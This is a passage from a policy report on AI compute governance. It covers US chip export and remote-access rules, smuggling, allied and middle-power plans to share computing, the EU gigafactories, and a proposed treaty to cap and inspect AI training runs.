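| Chinese company, newer chips | Licence, normally refused |

Another control applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China or the other embargoed countries. That is about 758 H100 chips, at 15,832 TPP each. Under the Diffusion Rule, a buyer could import more than twice that amount in a year without a licence.

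The rule is open for comment until January and could change. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests a split inside the government, because BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late in restricting chip sales to a company suspected of supplying China. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid upsetting relations with Beijing, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Future licences may therefore depend on diplomacy as well as security.

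### Renting chips abroad

Export controls traditionally cover the shipment of chips, but developers can use chips remotely. A Chinese developer that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened.

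Suppose a Malaysian company rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer. That is 15.8 million TPP, so the company must get an American licence by mid-February 2027 to continue, even though the chips are already in Malaysia. Suppliers must also check who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. These checks resemble the identity checks that Commerce proposed for American cloud providers in 2024, but the chip seller has to enforce them abroad.

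The rule adds up capacity across data centres that work as a single system, so a Chinese company that used smaller amounts at several unconnected sites would apparently stay below the threshold. This would be of little use for training a large model, which needs many linked chips, but could work for running agents. The rule also exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, which could help companies such as TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

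BIS has firm authority to attach conditions to new chip shipments, but its authority over chips already abroad is less certain. It treats a change to a prohibited use as a "transfer" even if the hardware stays where it is, a reading that is hard to reconcile with its older opinions on cloud services. WilmerHale notes that BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

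BIS also claims that some rentals have been illegal since 2023. Its older rule covered chips exported "for an entity" from China. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now says the rule applies when a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's compute. Companies had reason to read the rule differently, because it did not mention renting.

### Smuggling

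Smugglers move physical chips, usually by having a buyer in a permitted country order servers and then hiding the final customer. Prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with deceiving suppliers about where AI servers would end up. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 13 times a single quota under the Diffusion Rule.

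Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia, became the most prominent suspect. The Tech Portal reports that it bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years and denies diverting any to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies, so a large order from Southeast Asia is not in itself evidence of smuggling. Until the new rule, Megaspeed could earn money from Chinese customers without moving the chips out of Malaysia.

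The United States has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips. Senators have proposed requiring the Commerce Department to track AI chips and letting Congress review licences for sales to China. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips that enter or leave the country (Wong, *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*). Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would also have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

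The US Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threat gives Malaysia a reason to cooperate, but Malaysian inspectors cannot trace a chip after it leaves the country under false papers.

### Whether the limits concentrate compute

American controls on chip exports to China probably explain part of the recent rise in the American share of newly supplied AI compute, since Chinese companies would otherwise have bought far more chips. But the controls began in 2022, and the share rose most after 2024, when American companies were spending heavily on data centres at home. The Diffusion Rule's quotas cannot explain the rise, because they never applied. Exports to the Gulf may now lower the American share.

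Nvidia and other critics fear that American limits will send customers to Huawei. The limits have clearly helped Huawei inside China by removing much of its competition. There is little sign of customers switching elsewhere. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using 3,000 Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. American companies still supply over 95% of the chips in the Oxford survey of AI data centres. In early 2025 CSIS judged Huawei one to two generations behind Nvidia and unable to fill the gap soon.

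CSIS expected countries with quotas to seek a place in the favoured group, but said some might jointly build a modest AI system of their own. Plans for countries to share computing capacity follow a similar logic. CSIS also warned that the rule gave countries with quotas a reason to turn to open models, an area where China could come to lead. That would weaken American influence over software even if these countries kept buying American chips.

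The best-supported claim about chip controls is that they let Washington set terms for foreign data centres. Before Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024, their agreement required the Emirati company to end its relations with Huawei. Malaysia introduced its permits under American pressure. Data centres anywhere may now have to identify their customers to get more chips. China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". The description fits the rule's reach, since a Malaysian company may now need American permission to serve a Chinese customer from a building in Malaysia.

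The terms also favour American owners. A bank in São Paulo may want to run an open-weight model on its own advanced chips to protect itself against an American cut-off, but it now needs an American licence to import the chips. If its supplier files the monthly reports, Amazon can install the same chips in Brazil without a licence and rent them to the bank.

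## Plans for allied and middle-power countries to share computing capacity

Few countries can afford enough data centres to stop renting from American companies. Two groups of researchers have proposed that countries build computing capacity together. A Carnegie Endowment paper from June 2026 proposes a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. A November 2025 blueprint published by Oxford University's AI governance initiative calls for mid-sized countries to develop advanced AI without the United States or China. The EU's plan for large shared data centres offers some evidence of how hard either proposal would be to carry out.

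### A coalition of democracies with the United States

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies should host most of the world's AI data centres, and that not even the United States can build enough alone. American grids are short of power, legislators in several states have proposed blocking new data centres, and some foreign customers need data centres nearby or must keep their data in their own countries.

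The coalition would be a loose network of US allies and India, without a formal international structure. Members would speed up security reviews of one another's investments, accept one another's AI safety tests and agree on common rules for reporting incidents. The US might also give members better access to chips. The paper cites the Diffusion Rule as one model but suggests negotiating the terms with allies. Phillips-Robins advised Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who defended that rule.

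The Trump administration has started a similar initiative, Pax Silica, to secure the AI supply chain, and has floated a goal of $1 trillion in joint investment. The paper warns against relying too heavily on the Gulf states because they have ties to China and because Iran has struck Amazon's data centres there.

### What a year's delay costs

To find out what attracts data centres, Phillips-Robins and his colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt site filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips. They assumed that a large technology company pays for the site from its own cash, initially earns $10 for each hour of a chip's time, and keeps the chips busy 70% of the time. Rental prices fall as the chips age, and the company replaces them every four years. The model adds up 12 years of cash flows and a final value for the business, discounting future money by about 6% a year. On these assumptions,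 an American site is worth roughly $10 billion today.

| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

Most of the cost of delay comes from the discount rate. At a 6% rate, $10 billion of value received a year late is worth $10 billion ÷ 1.06 today, a loss of about $566 million. Electricity matters less because it costs under 5% of an American site's revenue in the model. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70–80% of the initial investment, and they cost about the same everywhere.

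These figures are less exact than they look. A six-month delay costs well over half as much as a full year's delay, because the model discounts year by year and a longer delay can push the purchase of chips into a later year. Doubling the six-month figure gives $706 million, which exceeds the model's full-year figure by more than the $102 million gap between a year's delay and doubled electricity prices.

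The comparison also depends on cheap American power. Industrial electricity costs about three times as much in Britain, according to the paper. Tripling the electricity price at the American site would cost roughly $880 million, as much as a delay of a year and a half, but a British project takes only about ten months longer than an American one. Expensive power therefore seems to hurt Britain more than slow construction does, which makes the paper's general advice against subsidising electricity less convincing there.

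### Which countries the model favours

The model ranks the United Arab Emirates first of ten countries, with a site there worth 3.5% more than one in the United States. The United States is second, followed by Finland, Canada and India, and Germany is last. The order largely follows the estimated time from approval to first operation, which ranges from 22 months in the Emirates to 42 in Germany, with the United States at 24. One more year of delay would drop the United States to fifth.

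The ranking does not account for the war with Iran. In a separate scenario, where a long war delays Emirati projects by a year and raises insurance and shipping costs, the Emirates fall to sixth.

The construction times for countries outside the United States are rough estimates, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe their confidence in them as moderate to low. The Indian estimate for sites that wait for a grid connection relies mainly on two projects by the same company.

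A bigger problem is that the model assumes the same revenue everywhere, although the paper reports that renting chips cost 23% more in South Korea. In the model, 5% more revenue adds about 8.5% to a site's value, so 23% more would add almost 40%, probably enough to put South Korea first. Those rental prices are for running AI models, not training them, and could change, as the paper acknowledges. Still, the ranking is a poor guide to where a company should build. The evidence that companies wait years for power is much stronger.

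The paper therefore advises governments to shorten the wait for grid connections and save their money. They could charge developers for a place in the queue, since industry insiders report that developers drop two-thirds of requests when they have to pay. They could also give priority to data centres that bring clean power or agree to use less power at peak times. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the EU could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if those centres cut their demand 1% of the time.

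### A frontier model from the middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls for "bridge powers" to build advanced models together. It uses the term for countries that have considerable talent, data and computing capacity, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The blueprint does not list the member countries. Its 29 authors include the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and a former scientific adviser to the Indian government. Their institutions are mostly in Canada and Europe, with one in South Korea.

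The case for pooling depends on a difference in cost between training a model and using it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the blueprint, compares training to writing a book and using the model to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so countries save by sharing that cost. Each country can then pay for its own use.

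The blueprint projects that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the hardware for the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. These figures are for one run and one cluster, and leading companies may pay for several a year. The projections only extrapolate from past growth, and the blueprint urges caution about them.

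Abecassis and colleagues think the partnership could find the researchers it needs. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States or China. That figure includes researchers who moved to California years ago, so it measures how many people the partnership could try to recruit rather than how many would come. Under the blueprint, the partnership would attract them with high salaries, powerful computers and a commitment to responsible development.

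Members of a joint AI project could contribute money, computers, data or staff, and receive rights to the models in proportion. A few core sites would bring researchers together, while other work could stay in national data centres. Appointed managers would run the project under the members' oversight, without seeking consensus on every decision. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus serve as precedents. Both took decades to reach their present position, and the plan's proponents accept that an AI project would have to move much faster.

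A country could avoid this expense by using open models, which anyone can download. The blueprint objects that some licences forbid military use, and that the United States or China may stop releases once models become dangerous enough. The second objection is stronger, but neither country has stopped releases yet. For most ministries and banks, an open model about six months behind the frontier is probably good enough.

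### The EU's gigafactories

Abecassis and colleagues expected the EU to have five "AI gigafactories" by 2027, each with over 100,000 AI chips. The EU now plans up to seven but has not chosen who will build them.

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body that buys supercomputers for its members, runs the competition. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports the funding, and slides from EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) list the preliminary minimum sizes.

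| For each site | Medium (up to four sites) | Large (up to three sites) |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| H100-equivalents at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the opening phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money for expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The opening phase would cost the EU up to €1 billion for all seven sites, and the expansion up to €4 billion. National governments would match both amounts, bringing public money to as much as €10 billion. According to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*, the Commission originally wanted to invest €20 billion. Only the first billion of EU money is secure, because the expansion depends on the next EU budget, which starts in 2028. The Commission hopes for at least €20 billion more from private investors.

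The EU has repeatedly delayed its competition to select AI gigafactory consortia. The Commission once aimed to pick the winners by the end of 2025, but the competition opened only in July 2026, with a November deadline. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported in October, citing unnamed sources, that nobody had bid. EuroHPC JU moved the deadline to 3 December, then gave bidders for medium sites until 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). In early November it kept the 3 December deadline for large sites, but it has since extended it to 30 December to give bidders more time to prepare, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

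Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the November delay very regrettable. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that she hopes projects will begin within a year. The winners have up to 18 months after signing to start operating, so some sites may not open before late 2028.

At full size, the seven sites would have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 3% of the world total at the end of 2025, and another year of growth like 2025's would reduce that share to 1%.

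The gigafactories also test the argument for pooling. Their public and private investment totals about $34 billion, more than the blueprint's estimate for the leading cluster in 2028, but it averages less than $5 billion for each of the seven sites, about a quarter of that estimate. A multinational project could try to train one model across several sites. France's supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol are working on a way for separate centres to do this without moving their data, but the blueprint acknowledges that chips in one place still perform better.

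### Existing ways of sharing

European governments already share smaller machines. EuroHPC JU has deployed 12 supercomputers, and researchers, companies and public bodies can apply for time on them, according to its *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). It is also setting up 19 "AI factories", with €2.6 billion of investment, that offer free support to small firms. These resources are useful for research and for adapting existing models, but JUPITER, in Germany, has about 24,000 AI chips, only about as many as the smallest gigafactory would need on its opening day.

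In 2026, 18 EU countries agreed with EuroHPC JU to buy computing time from the gigafactories jointly. They include France, Germany, Poland and Spain, but not the Netherlands or Belgium. Countries outside the EU could sign cooperation agreements that let their companies take part. The proposal for the gigafactory law, reproduced by EU Monitor, describes these as covering the conditions of access for foreign-controlled firms. Canada or South Korea could use such an agreement to join a project without waiting for a new partnership.

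Governments can also invest in data centres abroad to gain access to another country's electricity grid. France and the United Arab Emirates are pursuing a joint data-centre venture in France worth over $30 billion, with backing from MGX, an Emirati investment fund. Emirati investors would own part of the venture.

### Owners, off-switches and queues

| Plan | Who would own the chips | Who could switch them off | How users would get time |
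|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic coalition | Mostly large companies, many of them American | The company, the host country or the US government | By paying the market price |
| Middle-power partnership | The members, perhaps after renting at first | The members that host the sites | Probably in proportion to contributions |
| EU gigafactories | Groups of companies and public bodies, under an EU-controlled leader | The operator or the host country | Public buyers get a fixed share, and the operator sells the rest |

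The coalition would spread data centres among more countries without necessarily changing who owns them. If ten percentage points of the American share of AI compute moved to ten allied countries, the concentration index measured by host country would fall by about 1,300 points from its present level of over 5,000. If American companies owned the new sites, the index measured by the owner's home country would not change.

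Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that a foreign-owned data centre does not make its host country independent, but they think it gives the host some power, because the host can tax and inspect the site. They compare a group of host countries to OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Even a single-digit percentage of world capacity could hurt others if the hosts credibly threatened to take it offline. That threat works best against companies. A host that carried it out would lose its own service too, and the US government could still order the company to stop serving that country.

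The EU's rules offer more protection. The lead company in each gigafactory must be under EU control and, according to the slides, core operations must stay under EU or national jurisdiction. But American cloud companies may be major customers and run their part of the capacity themselves. The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) asked EuroHPC JU to reject groups in which non-European cloud companies hold a dominant position. The rule on control partly meets that request, but an American company such as Amazon or Microsoft could still rent much of a site that European public money helped to build.

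Public buyers would probably get no more than about a third of each site's computing capacity. A negotiating text from the Council of the EU (2025) caps the EU's purchase at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the host country can match it. If their share of capacity equals their share of the cost, the EU and the host would each get up to 17,000 chips in a site of 100,000. EuroHPC JU explained before the competition opened that the right to use this capacity would last five years and that each government would allocate its own share. Access rules might therefore differ for start-ups in, for example, Lisbon and Prague.

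Dividing hours this way works for many small jobs, but a frontier training run can occupy a whole cluster for months. The members of a middle-power partnership would have to agree on which model to train before dividing hours. The public shares of the seven gigafactories would total about 200,000 H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The partnership would need long rentals from the private owners to use the gigafactories as planned in the blueprint.

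### Countries outside both groups

The bank in São Paulo would gain little from any of these plans. As a democracy, Brazil could join the coalition, but the Carnegie model covers no country in Latin America or Africa. Giving members better chip terms would also leave other countries with worse ones, which was the main diplomatic complaint about the Diffusion Rule. The middle-power partnership would admit some countries as research partners, but only countries that already have substantial AI capacity could become full members. The gigafactories would serve users from "like-minded countries", mainly OECD members (mostly rich democracies) and countries that have a digital agreement with the EU.

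A policy brief for the G20's think-tank network, published by T20 Brasil in 2024, starts from the position of poorer countries. If they buy AI chips, they have less to spend on health and education, and the investment may fail. If they don't, they may fall far behind. The brief wants G20 governments to agree to:

- invest in open software and standards for computing, and plan shared regional data centres
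- forbid devices in chips that let someone monitor or disable them remotely, unless countries agree on an exception
- study the environmental damage, compensate communities near data centres and limit the largest sites' use of energy and water

The ban on remote control most directly addresses who could switch off the chips. It would protect a Brazilian data centre from an American command sent to its hardware, but not from a ban on new chips. The brief would allow exceptions for narrow, dangerous uses such as autonomous weapons, where remote inspection might build trust. Washington is unlikely to accept the general ban, since senators want the Commerce Department to track exported chips. The brief commits no money or machines.

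In September 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund that would accept computing time as well as money and help developers in countries without enough computing capacity. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for $3 billion. This is a fundraising target, and the money would have to cover training people and preparing data as well as computing. By the blueprint's estimate, the hardware for one leading cluster cost the same amount in 2025.

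A fund of that size could buy poorer countries a useful amount of computing time for adapting open models to local languages or running them in hospitals, but it could not give them their own frontier models. Renting that time from American clouds would be fastest but would leave these countries exposed to American sanctions. Shared regional centres would take longer to set up but would give them more control.

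### Objections and replies

The best-documented objection to these plans is that they are slow. The manager of a Czech gigafactory bid complained to Lupa.cz that Europe needs action instead of more paperwork. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that the Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, the same month the first chips arrived at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. By December, the site was running about 100,000 of them. The blueprint proposes giving managers more freedom, but the gigafactories were delayed because governments had to find money and companies had to agree on contracts. A partnership of countries with no common budget would face the same problems.

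Private spending is also far larger than these plans. The largest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, so the €30 billion gigafactory programme equals less than three weeks of their investment. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership need not match this and could concentrate on reliable models for governments and sensitive industries, and on new methods that need less computing power. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek and France's Mistral, which came close to the frontier for less money. This is a good argument for a partnership that stays slightly behind the frontier. It is weaker support for the claim that members would reach the frontier, and according to the blueprint, only frontier models would free them from dependence.

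Both plans would still depend on American chips. The blueprint acknowledges in its notes that ending this dependence would require separate investment in chip making. The EU has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies for the gigafactories. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) presents the American chips as a weakness of the project. Relying on them is a smaller weakness than renting from an American cloud, because chips already installed would keep working if the US banned sales of new ones.

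Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept dependence on the United States more openly. They call allied doubts about American reliability understandable but consider American technology indispensable. The month their paper appeared, the US government cut allied customers off from two Anthropic models, which made those doubts harder to dismiss. The coalition would need a binding American promise not to cut off access again, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues ask only that governments avoid erratic diplomacy.

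Either plan could also speed up a race to build dangerous AI. The Carnegie authors say they want to change where data centres go, not build more of them overall, and that a clear lead for democracies would reduce the pressure to neglect safety. But their reforms would speed up construction in every member country, and nothing in the plan would slow it elsewhere. A lead would also help safety only if the leading countries used it to take more time.

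The blueprint would add another frontier developer, and its aims include stronger military capabilities. The hope is that a responsible project would attract researchers away from careless ones and force companies to compete on safety. That might work if safety-minded researchers are scarce and willing to move. Neither plan sets a capability level at which its members would stop development.

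## A proposed treaty to cap and inspect AI computing

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and inspects AI chips. The paper defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt on building superintelligence would last until researchers can do so safely, which might take decades.

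### The limits on training

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; approved techniques only; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They deliberately set the upper limit below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Under the treaty, people could keep using those models, and a technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

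The treaty would also require members to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The reason for this number lies in how long such a group needs to reach the training limits:

time = limit ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and Scher and colleagues assume that it achieves half of that in practice.

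1. Sixteen chips do 16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second.
2. They reach 10^22 FLOP in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
3. They reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 times as long, or two years.

Someone with unregistered chips could therefore pass the lower limit in a week but would take much longer to reach the upper one. These estimates assume 50% utilisation, which is optimistic. At 30%, reaching the upper limit would take more than three years.

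### Registration, monitored sites and inspections

The American rule of November 2026 restricts foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies once their computing power reaches a set level. The proposed treaty's registration threshold is about 1/47 of that level and would cover university clusters and many small firms, but almost no private individuals.

Members would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared sites and submit a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction.

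Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it over the internet, as cloud customers already do. The agent in the Osaka booking could therefore still run on an existing model near Dublin, in a data centre monitored by inspectors.

Those inspectors would work at the sites continuously, with help from tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. They could rerun part of a declared job to check that the operator had described it truthfully. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training needs much faster links than running a finished model. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

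To find undeclared sites, the treaty would rely on spies, satellites, whistleblowers and "challenge inspections". A suspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each challenge inspection would need the consent of every member of the executive council, at first the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own soil. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but their version is much weaker in the two countries that matter most, because under the Convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

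### Non-members and the staged introduction

Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They would need permission to buy other advanced processors, such as those in phones. They could still rent AI chips in member countries, under the same monitoring, although the draft's notes allow for banning this too. A country that left the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

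If sanctions failed to stop a forbidden project, members could sabotage it, seize the chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. This legal basis is doubtful because the article covers self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Members could agree not to treat such strikes on each other as aggression, but a treaty cannot bind a country that has not joined it, and a strike on such a country could start a war.

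Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, and sketch one possible route. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, shared information and research on inspection methods. They would then tell each other every year about their most consequential systems and data centres, and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits and test inspections on each other only in the third stage, before opening the full treaty to other countries. The last two stages cover research on safety and, eventually, the careful development of superintelligence.

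### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The treaty is conceivable because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips need. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that this supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each item on the control list of the main nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

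Taiwan's diplomatic position need not be an obstacle. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but the IAEA inspects its reactors under an arrangement with the United States, and a similar arrangement could cover its chip factories. China's chip makers are a bigger difficulty, since they would need inspectors too.

The IAEA also shows that permanent monitoring of civilian industry is possible. It has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites worldwide. An AI inspectorate could copy much of that equipment, but its task would differ in three ways.

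Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. A chip looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model, so AI inspectors would need to know what it is computing, which may involve trade or military secrets.

Physics also fixes the amount of uranium that a bomb requires, whereas the computing needed for a dangerous model falls every year.

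Finally, the NPT does not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to open their weapons sites, but this treaty would put American and Chinese inspectors in each other's most valuable data centres. Arms control between Washington and Moscow is a closer precedent. Inspectors made hundreds of visits under the 1991 START treaty. Under the 1987 INF treaty, the two sides could watch the gates of each other's former missile factories for 13 years, but could not go inside. The United States left the INF treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

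The NPT's record would not be good enough either. It probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built bombs. Scher and colleagues believe a single failure with superintelligence could end humanity.

### An agency, a chip pact or an American partnership

Belfield borrows from the same nuclear institutions but would let development continue. He describes arrangements that could exist separately or together.

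An International AI Agency would resemble the IAEA. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the agency would check those rules, share research and eventually inspect data centres. This would require much less of governments than a ban, but the agency could be no stricter than its members' laws.

A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would let countries import the best chips only if the agency had approved their rules. Manufacturers would give each chip an identity number, and auditors would track it from owner to owner. This is the closest of Belfield's arrangements to current practice, because the United States already attaches conditions to chip exports. The agreement would give importers a strong reason to join, but it would have less influence over China, which makes its own chips.

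A partnership of the United States, its allies and companies would instead carry out the largest training runs itself, at a few well-guarded sites. Governments would then supervise one project instead of several competing ones. Belfield thinks the partnership would be more legitimate than a project run by one company or country. But the United States would lead it, and agreements with adversaries come only in its final phase. Until then, Beijing would have good reason to see it as a rival project. Allies would also worry about American control, a concern that has led middle powers to consider pooling their own computing.

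### What inspectors could miss

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that hidden chips would be hard to find. The table lists their judgements alongside the time each cluster would need to exceed the upper limit, again assuming 50% utilisation.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | FLOP in a year | Chance of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 3 × 10^27 | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 × 10^26 | Probably fairly easy |
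| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 × 10^25 | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 × 10^24 | May be quite difficult below this size |

Clusters of around 1,000 chips are the dangerous gap in such a treaty. Going by CoreWeave's figures, a cluster of that size would use about 1.5 megawatts, which its operator could plausibly attribute to a factory. In a year it could perform more than the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that Belfield gives for training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. Smuggling into China has already shown that thousands of chips can change hands without the authorities knowing where they are.

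A secret project would need people as well as chips, and any of those people might reveal it. The treaty would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. These protections would probably deter a company more than they would deter a government that can jail its staff or threaten their families.

The test based on cable speed reflects the training methods of 2025, but companies increasingly improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Much of that computing goes into producing the attempts, which looks like ordinary use, so inspectors at declared sites would need access to the code as well as the power meter.

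### A fixed limit and better algorithms

Fixed limits on computing get weaker as developers learn to train better models with the same amount. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post by IT之家. In 2024 Belfield called 10^26 the emerging standard for extra scrutiny and expected it to rise, but a law with a threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

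The treaty's limit is 100 times lower, which gives more time, though how much depends on the rate of progress. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) uses Epoch AI's approach of comparing models' abilities with their training compute, and estimates that the gain from better software is about sixfold a year.

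A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would fit under the 10^24 limit after a hundredfold efficiency gain, which would take a little over four years at the slower rate and about two and a half at the faster one. The registration threshold would become less effective even sooner. After two years of sixfold annual gains, less than half of one H100 could do the work of 16, so inspectors would have to search homes as well as data centres.

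For this reason, the treaty would also ban research into better training methods for general AI, training across scattered sites and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues think monitoring is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, whom inspectors could interview and whose jobs they could track. But a new idea may need only a few people with ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues concede that such work would be hard to detect.

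The research ban has also aged badly because AI now contributes to AI research. The proposal's assessment in August 2025 was that existing models could do little to advance this research by themselves. By November 2026, AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A treaty that let companies keep running such models would leave models capable of AI research running in every monitored data centre. Inspectors would have to check what the models were working on, which the proposal describes as a more invasive task.

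Limits on chips would still have some use despite these problems. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. The limits would therefore slow the search for better algorithms even if interviews failed to stop it, but governments would have to keep lowering the limits. The treaty lets the head of the technical body lower them for 30 days in an emergency, after which the United States and China must both agree.

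### Two governments with a veto

Companies would still own the monitored sites, but the American and Chinese governments would control what happens there. If a Brazilian hospital group wanted to train a model with 3 × 10^22 FLOP in São Paulo, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the training, unless the technical body had exempted medical work. The technical body would also give both governments everything it learned from other members' sites.

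The treaty allows chips to contain devices that let the council switch them off remotely. For a country that fears an American cut-off, the only improvement would be that China could veto one. China would also gain a say over Brazilian computing. The council itself would decide whether to admit more members.

Scher and colleagues defend the two-member council as a reflection of who leads in AI. It can also decide quickly if both members agree. Other countries would benefit mainly from greater safety, and would also keep their access to chips.

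### Admitted costs and the authors' replies

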